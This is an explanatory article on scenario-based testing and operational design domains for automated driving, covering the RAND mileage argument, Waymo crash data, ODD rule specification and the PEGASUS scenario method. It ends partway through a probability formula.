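# Scenario coverage and operational design domains in self-driving simulation tests, and their use for auditing generated training worlds

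## Why are self-driving cars tested by scenario instead of by distance?

In scenario-based testing, testers judge a self-driving car by how it behaves in selected traffic situations, which they stage in simulation, on a closed track or on public roads. Developers adopted this method because judging a car by counting its crashes takes more miles than anyone can drive before the car enters service.

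These tests evaluate an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that performs the whole driving task without human supervision under stated conditions. SAE International, an engineering association, divides driving automation into numbered levels, the top three of which describe an ADS. A level 3 system drives itself in specified conditions while a person stays in the driver's seat, ready to take over on request. A level 4 system needs no such person within its specified conditions. The robotaxis of Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving project, are at this level. A level 5 system would drive under all conditions, but no such vehicle exists yet, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an account by the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) of its own study.

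### How many miles would be enough?

The standard statement of the distance problem comes from Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. They asked how far a self-driving fleet would have to drive without killing anyone to show that it does no worse than human drivers. Their benchmark was the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, based on 32,719 road deaths that year.

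Let F be the chance of a death in any one mile, and assume that it is the same for every mile. The chance of getting through one mile without a death is 1 − F, and the chance of getting through n miles is (1 − F)ⁿ. Now take a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers and ask how long a clean run would have to be before luck could explain it only 5% of the time. That means solving (1 − F)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F). Because F is tiny, ln(1 − F) is almost exactly −F, and the formula shrinks to

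n ≈ −ln(0.05) / F ≈ 3 / F

If F is the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, n is about 275 million miles. Driving that far without a death shows, with 95% confidence, that a fleet's death rate is no higher than the human rate. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

This is a lower bound because it assumes no deaths. With one death, the same binomial reasoning gives roughly 435 million miles. The bound also applies only to a modest claim. Measuring the death rate, or showing that the car is clearly better than human drivers, takes many more miles, as Kalra and Paddock's figures for 95% confidence show.

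| What the miles have to show | Deaths (human rate 1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human rate, with no such event during the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% better than the human rate, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

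The required distance grows as the event gets rarer, so the safer the car, the harder it is to prove its safety by driving. A test programme could drive the distances in the top row for crashes and injuries, but not for deaths. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers would need other methods as well, including simulation and scenario tests.

One reply is that nobody starts from total ignorance. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) applies conservative Bayesian inference, in which an assessor states a partial prior belief, such as their confidence that the car already meets some target, and then uses the least favourable probability distribution consistent with it. In one example, this reduces the required death-free distance from 275 million miles to 69 million. But the prior confidence needs its own evidence, which has to come from something other than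 the miles driven.

### Why a software change weakens the evidence

The derivation above used one value of F for all n miles. Strigini (2025) points out in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a system-safety mailing list, that the RAND argument assumes neither the system nor the way people use it changes. But self-driving software is updated, and the new version may have lost some faults and gained others, so miles driven before the update may not reflect its failure rate. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) takes the strict position that testing supports a reliability claim only for the version of the software that was tested.

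If that rule is taken literally, a developer whose fleet drives five million miles a week could not change its software for the 55 weeks needed to reach 275 million miles.

Discarding all the earlier miles seems too strict, though, if there is good reason to think the new conditions are no more dangerous than the old. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) examines how much of the old evidence still counts. In its example, a car has driven through a winter and will now drive through a summer in the same city, and the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous. In that case, 1,000 failure-free situations in winter count for only about 120 in summer, and further winter driving adds less and less. The example keeps the software fixed, and the paper leaves updates to future work. Updates may well be harder to handle,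 because weather and traffic statistics can support the belief that summer is no more dangerous, but no equally simple evidence supports the same belief about a new release.

### What Waymo's fleet has shown

When Kalra and Paddock wrote their paper, Google's 55 test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Its cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. That is 82% fewer, or about 841 fewer crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Crashes with a serious injury or a death were 95% less frequent.

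Such a comparison depends on how one estimates the crash rate of human drivers. Waymo uses police records from the counties where it operates, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. For injury crashes, it also adds an allowance for the 32% that people never report. Without that allowance, the reduction would still be about 74%. IIHS sorted the crash reports for 2021 to 2024 by its own criteria and also found a reduction, with 81% fewer injury crashes over about 50 million driverless miles. Waymo is the only operator that publishes its driverless mileage, so nobody can make the same comparison for other operators.

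The practical half of the RAND argument is therefore dated. Waymo's fleet has now driven nearly the 275 million miles that were once expected to take a decade, and the result on injuries is hardly in doubt. But Waymo reports that it has too few miles for a statistically significant result on fatal crashes. Being close to 275 million miles doesn't settle the question, because that figure assumes one unchanged system drives the whole distance without any deaths, and Waymo's total combines many software releases.

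The timing of the miles matters more for testing. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, and it could collect driverless miles in bulk only by putting driverless cars on the road. Fleet data can show afterwards whether the decision to release was sound, but it cannot justify the first release and supports the next one only indirectly. Waymo uses a safety case to decide beforehand whether a release is safe enough, and later uses crash statistics to check that process.

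A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Under UL 4600, a US safety standard for autonomous products, a developer has to validate the argument before deployment and keep it up to date with data from the road, according to AutoVision News. Most of the evidence used before deployment comes from testing the system in scenarios.

### Testing by scenario

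A scene is a snapshot of the traffic and its surroundings at one moment. A scenario is a sequence of scenes over time, with its surroundings, its actors and their actions. The actors include the ego vehicle, which is the vehicle under test. *SceML* (2021), a paper on a graphical language for describing scenarios, uses a simple scenario throughout, in which the ego vehicle and a bicycle start off together at an intersection. A tester can vary the light, the cyclist's speed and the distance between the car and the bicycle, and run the situation hundreds of times in a simulator before trying it with a real car and bicycle.

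For example, Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and put the Waymo software into them in simulation. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This test did not require 275 million miles of driving, but it covered only crashes that human drivers had already had, and the software may crash in ways that people do not.

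*Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual steps, drawing on earlier research projects such as PEGASUS in Germany. Testers first collect classes of scenarios from experts, regulations or recorded traffic, and write down what the car must do in each class. They then pick particular cases from each class and run them. Each run is judged against the requirement, often by a measured quantity such as the time left before a collision, and the results go into the safety case.

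The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of stated conditions, such as roads, weather and traffic, for which the developer designed the ADS. Developers can describe it using standard taxonomies. Coverage is the share of a defined set of situations or requirements that the tests have exercised.

Selecting hard cases does not always find faults sooner than waiting for those cases to turn up in traffic, as Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) show in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*. They treat driving as a random draw from the situations that traffic produces, and scenario testing as a deliberate spread of tests over classes of situations. Suppose the car has a single fault, which appears in only one of 100 classes, and the tester gives every class the same number of tests. The faulty class then gets 1% of the tests. If that class makes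 up 0.1% of real traffic, scenario testing covers it ten times as often as driving would, and will probably find the fault sooner. If it makes up 10% of real traffic, driving encounters it ten times as often as scenario testing does, so scenario testing will probably take longer to find the fault.

The faults that each method finds also differ in how much they affect safety. Zhao and colleagues cite an old study of large IBM software systems, in which more than 60% of the faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation. A search for hard scenarios can turn up many faults like these, and repairing them makes the car barely safer. Ordinary driving tends to expose the faults that will hurt someone, but it does so slowly and puts the public at risk.

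### What scenario testing takes for granted

Arguing that a car is safe from the distance it has driven requires few assumptions but a great many miles. Scenario testing reduces the mileage by relying on more assumptions, and Neurohr and colleagues list 16 conditions for which a developer should have evidence before the results can support a safety case.

A list of scenarios can be incomplete, because experts miss things and recorded data contains only what happened where and when someone was recording. A developer therefore has to argue either that the classes of scenario on the list together cover everything the car can meet, or that it is safe to leave some out. Neurohr and colleagues point out that a complete list does not by itself reduce testing, because every class on it still needs tests. The saving comes from excluding classes, and each claim that a class is safe to exclude could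 be wrong. The list also goes out of date as new kinds of vehicle, new traffic rules and human reactions to driverless cars change what happens on the road.

Testers also have to generalize from a few tested cases to the whole class. If the car copes with a cyclist at 15 km/h and at 20 km/h, they would like to conclude that it copes at 17 km/h. That inference is sound only if small changes in the situation lead to small changes in the car's behaviour. This is plausible for braking but much less so for perception, because ADS perception often relies on machine learning, and a learned classifier can switch from right to wrong after a minor change in its input. Picking a finite set of values from a continuous range also leaves gaps, and a rare but dangerous combination may lie in one of them.

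The remaining conditions concern measurement. A search that steers towards dangerous cases depends on how well it measures danger, and it can find only dangers that the simulator reproduces. The simulator also needs validation, including its models of sensors and other road users and the way they interact. Finally, testers have to turn thousands of passes and failures into a statement about safety. A plain success rate may be enough for passenger comfort but probably not for collisions.

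Scenario testing is still worthwhile despite these assumptions, because it has no obvious substitute before a first release and the assumptions can at least be examined one at a time. But they make a large number of passed tests weak evidence of safety until someone has shown where the tests came from.

### The same question for generated worlds

The same problem now arises with general agents, which are AI systems meant to act across many kinds of tasks and environments. Developers can train such an agent in worlds made by a world generator, a learned model that produces interactive environments, as video, 3D scenes or simulated software, from a prompt or a starting state. The generator can make environments far faster than people can inspect them, so nobody has looked at most of the worlds the agent learns in. Like a car's mileage, a count of worlds or of hours spent in them doesn't show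 an auditor which situations the agent has practised and which it has never met. To find out, the auditor would have to do as the car testers did and decide which situations matter, then check whether the worlds include them.

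## How is an operational design domain specified?

A developer specifies an operational design domain (ODD) by going through a standard list of road, weather and traffic attributes and stating the values of each in which the car may drive. Testers derive scenarios from these rules, and the car's software applies the same rules on the road to decide when to stop driving.

### From "driving mode" to an international standard

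The term "operational design domain" (ODD) comes from SAE J3016, which defines the levels of driving automation. The first version, in 2014, used "driving mode", which SAE later dropped because it was imprecise and left out many of the relevant conditions. In the current edition, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an ODD can include limits on weather, place and time of day, and traffic or road features that must be present or absent. For example, an ODD might restrict a vehicle to a particular military base, in daylight, at up to 25 mph. Such limits usually reflect what the technology can do, but they can also be business decisions.

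J3016 does not specify which attributes a developer must describe. Khastgir (2020), in *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)*, set out a minimum list of attributes for the British Standards Institution (BSI), numbered PAS 1883, but did not prescribe a format for the rules. ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), the international standard ISO 34503, built on the list and added format requirements. BSI's *PAS 1883:2025* (2025) is now a guide to applying the ISO standard.

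### The hierarchy of attributes

ISO 34503 divides the ODD into scenery elements, environmental conditions and dynamic elements. Scenery covers everything with a fixed location, including things whose state changes, such as a drawbridge. The table gives the next two levels, with some of the examples taken from Khastgir's list.

| Top level | Attribute | Sub-attributes (examples) |
|---|---|---|
| Scenery elements | Zones | Geo-fenced areas, school zones, streets where tall buildings block positioning signals |
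| | Drivable area | Road type, geometry, lanes, signs, edge, surface |
| | Junctions | Roundabouts, intersections |
| | Special, basic and temporary structures | Tunnels, rail crossings, street lights, road works |
| Environmental conditions | Weather | Air temperature, wind, rainfall, snowfall |
| | Particulates | Fog, dust, smoke |
| | Illumination | Day, night, cloud cover, artificial light |
| | Connectivity | Links to other vehicles and to infrastructure, satellite positioning |
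| Dynamic elements | Traffic agents | Type, density, flow, presence of emergency vehicles |
| | Subject vehicle (the ego vehicle) | Speed |

Some branches go deeper. Under the road surface, for instance, Khastgir lists damage, and under damage cracks, potholes, ruts and swells.

Including an attribute in an ODD includes all its predefined sub-attributes, so a developer who allows "rainfall" also allows a cloudburst. If the car can handle only light rain, the ODD must specify light rain. Similarly, including a zone includes everything inside it unless another rule excludes something.

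### What the rules look like

A developer can include a value in the ODD, exclude it, or allow it only under a condition. Khastgir gives one example ODD both as a checklist and as text. The checklist has a "yes" for motorways, but the text excludes them in rain, which separate yes-or-no answers cannot express. In ISO's example of a condition, a car may drive at 70 km/h in dry weather but only 40 km/h in rain.

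Here is a small ODD for an invented robotaxi service in Norhaven, an invented port city:

1. Allow public roads inside the mapped boundary of central Norhaven.
2. Do not allow motorways, tunnels or rail crossings.
3. Do not allow school zones between 07:30 and 09:00 on school days.
4. Allow asphalt and concrete surfaces, dry or wet.
5. Do not allow ice, snow or standing water on the road.
6. Allow rainfall up to 7.6 mm/h, averaged over one minute.
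7. Allow visibility of 200 m or more.
8. Allow daylight. Allow night only where the street lights are working.
9. Allow other vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians.
10. Allow speeds up to 50 km/h, or up to 30 km/h when rainfall exceeds 2.5 mm/h.

Suppose the car is driving at 28 km/h along a wet asphalt street in the centre at 11:00 on a Tuesday, with rain at 4 mm/h and visibility of 800 m. It is inside its ODD. The rain triggers the lower speed limit in line 10, and the car is obeying it.

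If a power cut puts out the street lights at 22:00 on a clear, dry night, the car is outside its ODD. It now breaks line 8, and breaking any one line is enough, even though it satisfies all the others.

At noon in October, wet leaves cover the road. Neither line 4 nor line 5 mentions leaves, so whether the car is inside its domain can't be decided without a default rule that either allows or excludes unlisted conditions. Khastgir's list includes "surface contamination", with leaves as an example, so a developer who had worked through it would probably have written a rule for them.

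### Rules that a computer can check

Rules written in prose are of little use to a simulator. In April 2025, the standards association ASAM released OpenODD, a data model for writing an ODD in machine-readable form (ASAM, 2025). Developers can store the rules as a spreadsheet, in YAML (a plain-text format for structured data) or in a language that also describes scenarios. If the ODD and the scenarios are in the same language, a tester can more easily check whether each scenario lies inside the ODD, outside it or at its boundary.

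*VeriODD* (Rafie, Schindler and Rausch, 2025) presents a tool that does this kind of check for YAML files. In its example, a parking assistant accepts a parking space if the space is more than 12 m long and on a curve, unless the surface is a puddle or snow and the space is also on the shoulder or partly in the car's lane. The tool turns these rules into a logical formula and passes it to a solver, a program that searches for values that make the formula true. Given a snow-covered, 13 m space on the shoulder of a curve, the solver finds no solution, so the situation is outside the ODD. The tool can also check whether any situation could satisfy the rules.

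Such a check can pass a situation because facts are missing. If the description of the parking space omits the surface, the solver can assign a harmless one, so it reports that the situation fits the ODD. To detect undecidable cases, a tester would have to run a second query to check whether the same facts also fit a situation outside the ODD. If both answers are yes, the facts are not enough to decide whether the situation is inside the ODD.

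### The place and the moment

ISO separates the ODD from two other sets of conditions. The target operational domain (TOD) is the set of conditions in the place where the car will be deployed. The current operational domain (COD) is the set of conditions around the car at a given moment. In January, for example, Norhaven's TOD includes snow and the robotaxi's ODD does not, while the COD may be a dry street at noon.

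The car may drive itself as long as the COD lies within the ODD. Conditions in the TOD but outside the ODD need another plan, such as keeping the fleet in the depot on snowy days.

ISO confusingly describes the TOD as often larger than the ODD, then says two paragraphs later that the ODD can generally be expected to be larger. Either can be true of a given service, but a car will meet conditions outside its ODD only if the TOD extends beyond it. Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, argues that ambiguous definitions of the ODD have caused many misunderstandings, and proposes formal definitions.

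### Leaving the ODD

To detect that it is leaving its ODD, the car has to measure current conditions and compare them with the rules. It should also predict an exit early enough to act before it happens. Sometimes the car can stay inside its ODD by changing its behaviour. For example, when rain in Norhaven passes 2.5 mm/h, the robotaxi slows to 30 km/h.

If the car cannot stay inside its operational design domain, a system with level 3 automation has to alert the person in the driver's seat early enough for them to respond and take over. If nobody takes over, a level 4 system has to carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre itself, which ends with the car stopped in a stable position, for example at the side of the road.

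A brief change in conditions does not always count as an exit from the ODD. In one of SAE's examples, a level 3 system that needs visible lane lines crosses a short stretch of faded ones by following the car ahead and using its map. It asks the person to take over only if the lines disappear for longer. Developers can write such tolerances into the ODD, for instance by allowing up to two minutes of heavy rain. A strict limit makes the car stop more often, which is dangerous in dense traffic, but a lenient one lets it drive for longer in conditions it may not be able to handle.

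Under ISO 34503, testing should cover driving within the ODD, crossing its boundary, and attempts to switch the system on outside it, which the system should reject. But the standard excludes monitoring requirements, so it does not specify how reliably a car must recognize the conditions in its ODD.

Ünal, Dierend and colleagues (2026), in *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain*, tested whether vision-language models, which take images and text as input, could recognize the conditions in an operational design domain without special training. They collected 2,320 images, ten for each of 232 conditions such as types of road marking, damaged surfaces and kinds of precipitation. They measured recall, the share of images in which a model named the labelled condition. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 0.73, GPT-4o 0.72, Llama 4 Maverick 0.67 and Molmo-72B 0.45. For weather alone, Maverick had the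 highest recall, at 0.77, while Molmo reached 0.32.

GPT-4o's recall depended heavily on the prompt. It was 0.40 when the model received all 232 conditions as a single list, and rose to 0.73 when the researchers split the list among five prompts, each for one specialist role, and asked for step-by-step reasoning. The five-prompt method used more than 24,000 tokens of text per image, a heavy load for a car that has to check its surroundings continuously.

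The researchers judged a recall of 0.73 too low for a car to rely on such a model alone, but they recommend the models for offline work, such as checking a route in advance, where people can catch the errors. The test was easier than real driving in one respect, because the images showed each condition clearly and mostly in daylight. But a moving car gets many views of the same condition, and the models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may well score higher.

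Each test image had only one label, so this experiment could not measure false alarms. On a second dataset, with coarser categories such as roads, buildings and standard signs, all four models had recall above 0.9. But 29% of Gemini's detections were wrong, compared with 18% of GPT-4o's. A monitor with that many false alarms could stop the car for no reason.

### Attributes nobody listed

ISO concedes that in practice an ODD "will not be exhaustive enough to cover all attributes or occurrences" in the place of deployment. Its remedy is a clear boundary and a fallback manoeuvre for when the car crosses it. In Norhaven, this works for snow because the ODD has a rule about it. But the ODD doesn't list leaves, so a monitor that compares current conditions with the listed attributes never starts the fallback for them.

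A default rule for unlisted things is of limited help. If the rule excludes them, the robotaxi will be outside its ODD much of the time, because almost any street contains something nobody thought to list. If the rule allows them, the developer has promised that the car can handle conditions no one has considered.

### Combinations of permitted values

The rules in the Norhaven ODD may each be reasonable alone but still allow a dangerous combination of conditions. They allow 7 mm/h of rain at night with 200 m of visibility and street lights reflecting off wet asphalt. Khastgir warns developers to consider combined weather, such as heavy rain with a strong breeze, but a developer cannot examine every combination. Ten attributes with five values each give nearly ten million combinations. According to *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426 on the Type Approval* (Ciuffo, Reich and colleagues,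 2025), EU rules require the manufacturer to show that the car is also safely controlled in untested conditions within its ODD.

Conditional rules can exclude bad combinations of conditions once someone has found them. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) uses simulation results to refine the ODD boundaries for an automated parking system. Under one combination of light, visibility and sun angle, the car is inside its ODD only up to 43.79 km/h. But the published rules contradict each other. In the same conditions, at 60 km/h without rain, one rule places the car outside the ODD and another places it inside. Long lists of conditional rules probably need an automatic consistency check before anyone relies on them.

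### Vague values

ISO's example and Khastgir's classification both put "light rain" below 2.5 mm/h. This threshold is imprecise because rainfall can change within seconds and over tens of metres. A rain gauge averaging over one minute and a weather radar averaging over a wide area can give different readings for the same street, and the rain falling on the car may be much heavier than either average. Khastgir therefore requires developers to state the time and area over which they measure rainfall. Line 6 of the Norhaven ODD gives the time but not the area, so it is still incomplete.

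Daylight is harder to specify because sources disagree about the threshold. Khastgir defines day as above 2,000 lux, night as below 1 lux, and low ambient light as the range in between. In Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance's table, "sunlight" starts at about 108 lux. A gloomy afternoon at 500 lux is therefore low ambient light under Khastgir's definitions but sunlight in the table. If line 8 of the Norhaven ODD is read with Khastgir's definitions, it has no rule for dusk.

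Even the examples in PAS 1883 contain such faults. One limits the "radius of curvature" of a bend to less than 1/500 m, which is literally two millimetres. The limit was presumably meant to apply to curvature, which would require bends to have a radius of at least 500 m. Another example covers a trial in a London park. Its checklist allows snow and standing water in "small depths only" without giving a figure, and its text version omits the depth restriction.

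### The unlimited ODD of level 5

ISO 34503 defines the ODD of a level 5 system as unlimited, meaning that "operation is possible everywhere". SAE's definition is narrower, requiring a level 5 system to work anywhere in its region of the world, in all road conditions that a typically skilled human driver could reasonably manage. The system may pull over and wait in a white-out snowstorm, on a flooded road or on glare ice.

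A level 5 ODD therefore does have a boundary, but it depends on what a human driver could manage instead of on a list of attributes. This makes it harder to check, because no instrument can measure whether a typical driver would cope, whereas a rain gauge can show whether rainfall has passed 7.6 mm/h. A single failure, such as on a road the system cannot drive, does not disprove a level 5 claim either, because SAE bases the level on what the manufacturer designed the system to do.

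Testers of such a system would also struggle to state their coverage, because "everywhere" is not a defined set of situations.

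## How does the PEGASUS method turn traffic into test scenarios?

PEGASUS, a German research project, developed a procedure for turning recorded traffic into tests for self-driving cars. Its researchers sorted traffic situations into types and described each type by ranges of measurable values, such as speeds and distances. Testers then pick values from those ranges and run the resulting scenarios, mostly in simulation.

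The PEGASUS project ran from January 2016 to June 2019 and cost about 34.5 million euros, including 16.3 million in subsidies. Its 17 partners included five carmakers, the suppliers Bosch and Continental, and the German Aerospace Center (DLR), which coordinated the work. According to DLR's web page *PEGASUS*, existing tests were either too slow and expensive or incomplete, which made it practically impossible to bring automated driving to market.

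The partners all worked on one example, the "highway chauffeur". PEGASUS describes it as a level 3 system for motorways that drives at up to 130 km/h, follows stop-and-go traffic, changes lanes and brakes in an emergency.

### From requirements to a safety argument

The partners first wrote down what the highway chauffeur had to do. *PEGASUS* (Speh, Brade and colleagues, 2019), the final report on Bosch's part of the project, describes some of the corrections this required. An early draft let the car infer a wet road from the driver switching on the wipers, but someone who isn't driving has no reason to turn them on. It also relied on a warning triangle to identify a broken-down vehicle on the hard shoulder, although people don't always put one out.

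The next step was to gather evidence about traffic from test drives, field studies, driving simulators, accident records, laws and standards. The source of a scenario affects what a test result means. Coping with a situation in which a person crashed supports the claim that the car is safer than a human driver, while failing in one that people normally handle counts against it. Other scenarios come from suspected automation risks, which exist only because a machine is driving. Passing one of these tests doesn't support the claim, since a human driver would not have had the problem.

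The recordings went into a database run by fka, a vehicle research company in Aachen. Its software converted them to a common format, calculated how dangerous each situation was and assigned it to a logical scenario, a type of situation defined by parameter ranges. The database could also supply the distribution of each parameter in the recorded traffic (Zlocki, 2019).

Testers then added pass criteria and divided the work between three settings:

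- In simulation, software varied the parameters of all the logical scenarios and searched for critical cases, such as crashes.
- On the test track, engineers ran a smaller selection with a real car, including tests that regulations or consumer ratings already prescribed. They also used the results to check the simulation.
- On public roads, they could choose the route, weather and time of day, but not the scenario. Surprises from these drives went back into the database, and testers could replay them in simulation.

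Groh, Wagner and colleagues explain that the settings had to overlap because nobody can validate a simulator as a whole. Testers instead run the same scenario on the road and in simulation. If the results match, they can use the simulator to try variations of that scenario.

The results finally went into a safety argument, which was meant to show that the PEGASUS method was a suitable way to produce evidence about the tested kind of car on motorways. The partners themselves sometimes misunderstood this, and Speh and colleagues had to explain repeatedly that the argument was not about whether the tested car was safe. A developer who uses the method still has to make the safety case for its own car.

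### Words, ranges and fixed values

*Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer, 2018) proposes describing the same scenario at three levels of detail, because experts looking for hazards need descriptions they can discuss and a simulator needs exact numbers.

A functional scenario is a description in words, taken from an agreed vocabulary. A logical scenario replaces the words with parameter ranges. It can also include probability distributions and conditions that link parameters, such as the condition that an overtaking car must be faster than the car it overtakes. A concrete scenario has one fixed value for every parameter. Only a concrete scenario can be run, and it becomes a test case once someone adds the behaviour expected of the car.

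PEGASUS also sorted the contents of a scenario into layers. *6-Layer Model for a Structured Description and Categorization of Urban Traffic* (Scholtes, Westhofen and colleagues, 2020) traces how this layer model grew from four layers to six. The table arranges a PEGASUS example, in which the car approaches a traffic jam, by layer and level of detail.

| Layer | Functional | Logical | Concrete |
|---|---|---|---|
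| 1. Road | Three-lane motorway, in a curve | Lane width 2–4 m, curve radius 600–900 m | 3 m, 700 m |
| 2. Traffic infrastructure | Signs for a 100 km/h limit | Sign position 0–200 m | 150 m |
| 3. Temporary changes, such as road works | None | None | None |
| 4. Moving objects | Ego vehicle in the middle lane approaches a slow-moving jam | Ego speed 80–130 km/h, jam speed 0–30 km/h, ego distance 50–300 m | 100 km/h, 30 km/h, 200 m |
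| 5. Environment | Summer, rain | 10–40 °C, rainfall 0.1–10 mm/h | 20 °C, 2 mm/h |
| 6. Digital information, such as map data and radio messages | Not in the example | Not in the example | Not in the example |

The layers let a tester change one part of a scenario and keep the rest. For example, a tester can leave out the weather when testing how the car plans its path, but not when testing its cameras. But the layers are not independent, because rain in layer 5 makes the road in layer 1 slippery.

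### One cut-in and its variations

In a cut-in, another car moves from the neighbouring lane into the space ahead of the ego vehicle. A tester could turn this functional scenario into a logical one with four parameters and sample each at regular steps.

| Parameter | Range | Step | Values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ego speed | 80 to 130 km/h | 10 km/h | 6 |
| Gap when the other car starts to change lanes | 10 to 60 m | 5 m | 11 |
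| Speed of the other car relative to the ego vehicle | −40 to 0 km/h | 10 km/h | 5 |
| Time taken by the lane change | 2 to 6 s | 1 s | 5 |

In one concrete scenario, the ego vehicle drives at 110 km/h, the other car is 30 m ahead and 20 km/h slower, and the lane change takes 4 s. If neither car changes speed, the gap shrinks by 22 m during the lane change, to about 8 m.

Combining all the values of the four parameters in the table gives 6 × 11 × 5 × 5 = 1,650 concrete scenarios. Adding four types of weather, three light levels, three road curvatures and three lane counts multiplies this by 108, to 178,200. At 20 seconds each, one simulator running in real time would need about 41 days. That is feasible, especially on many computers at once, but it covers only one type of situation in coarse steps. Halving the steps of the four parameters raises the total to about two million.

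Some of these combinations are not really cut-ins. With a gap of 10 m, a closing speed of 40 km/h and a 6-second lane change, the ego vehicle draws level with the other car after 0.9 s if it doesn't brake. The other car has barely left its lane by then, so the danger is a collision from the side. A condition linking gap, closing speed and lane-change time would remove such cases from the logical scenario, and the tester could put them in another.

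Adding more vehicles multiplies the number of scenarios again. In an example from Speh and colleagues, an aggressive motorcyclist cuts in front of the ego vehicle while another vehicle follows close behind. Hard braking might save the motorcyclist but cause a rear-end crash, so the ego vehicle should brake early and gently, and perhaps move towards the right edge of its lane. Adding a following vehicle with five possible distances and five possible speeds would multiply 178,200 scenarios by 25, to almost 4.5 million.

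Testers can reduce the number of tests by choosing representative values or values at the edges of a range. Menzel and colleagues point out that this produces tests systematically but does not meaningfully measure coverage.

### A catalogue based on collisions

Testers also need to know which types of situation to include. Lists based on experience tend to overlap, and a recorded situation can fit several entries or none. PEGASUS therefore used a catalogue of base scenarios derived from the ways another object could hit the ego vehicle.

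The derivation assumes that the ego vehicle drives straight ahead at constant speed. The "challenger" is the object the ego vehicle will collide with unless it reacts. The collision can be at the ego vehicle's front, side or rear, and the challenger can start from any of eight positions around it. Many of these combinations are equivalent. For a frontal collision, the challenger can start ahead in the same lane, ahead in a neighbouring lane (the ordinary cut-in) or alongside. If it starts further back, it has to draw alongside first, so that case needs no separate scenario.

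A scenario includes other vehicles only if they make the challenger harder or easier to deal with. They may block an escape route, hide the challenger from view or cause its behaviour, as when a braking lorry makes the car behind it swerve. In the motorcycle example, the vehicle behind the ego vehicle would block an escape route. Testers can describe such vehicles in less detail than the challenger, which keeps the number of parameters down.

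The catalogue is a stronger basis for test scenarios than a list written from memory, because anyone can check whether its positions and collision types leave a gap. But it is complete only within its assumptions, which limit it to traffic moving in one direction and exclude crashes that involve no second object, such as skidding off an icy road. Situations with several challengers at once needed further research.

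### Which crashes should the car have avoided?

Some cut-ins leave no room to react, so a crash in simulation does not always mean that the car drove badly. Japan's SAKURA project, which ran from 2018 to 2021, and the international standard ISO 34502 count a crash against the car only if the situation was reasonably foreseeable and a competent, careful human driver could have prevented the crash.

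For a cut-in, a simple model of that driver gives an answer. Suppose the driver takes t seconds to react and then brakes with deceleration a, while the other car keeps its speed. If the ego vehicle is closing in at speed v, the gap it needs is

d = v·t + v² / (2a)

The first term is the distance lost while the driver reacts, and the second is the distance lost while braking. In a 2-second cut-in with a closing speed of 40 km/h, a driver with a reaction time of 1 s and a deceleration of 6 m/s² needs 21.4 m. A crash is therefore excusable if the cut-in happens at 20 m, but not if it happens at 25 m. The formula does not include the ego vehicle's speed, so the result is the same for all six speeds in the example, although speed still affects how severe a crash is.

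The verdict depends heavily on the assumed driver. With a reaction time of 0.75 s, the required gap falls to 18.6 m, and the crash at 20 m becomes the car's fault. On a wet road where the driver can brake at only 4 m/s², the required gap rises to 26.5 m, and the crash at 25 m becomes excusable. Deciding whether a cut-in is reasonably foreseeable also requires a threshold for how rare is too rare to matter, because recorded traffic gives only its frequency.

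PEGASUS also considered using human performance as a benchmark, but its partners could not generalize from one version of a scenario to another. How people coped with one version in a driving simulator did not show how they would cope with a variation. A driver model avoids this problem because testers can calculate its response to all 1,650 cut-ins, but the results are only as good as the model.

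### What PEGASUS delivered and what it left open

On 13 May 2019, the partners presented a worked-out method, common data formats, a scenario database, and simulator models of radar and camera sensors (Pfeffer, 2019, *Manufacturers present Results on Automated Driving*). Their way of describing scenarios also became part of the SOTIF standard, which deals with systems that work as built but cannot cope with a situation.

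The PEGASUS partners did not find a way to express the safety of the highway chauffeur as a single figure. *Formalizing scenarios for safety testing* (Hungar, 2018) had outlined a possible approach, in which testers would list all hazards, such as cut-ins and obstructions, determine the exposure, criticality and severity of each, and sum the results to get the overall risk. According to Speh and colleagues, the partners realised that they could neither guarantee a complete list of scenarios nor determine how likely a concrete scenario was. Without those probabilities, they could not convert test results into crashes per kilometre and compare them with human accident statistics.

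Speh and colleagues break the problem down into a product of probabilities:

P(crash) = P(potentially critical situation) × P(it becomes critical) × P(crash once it is critical)

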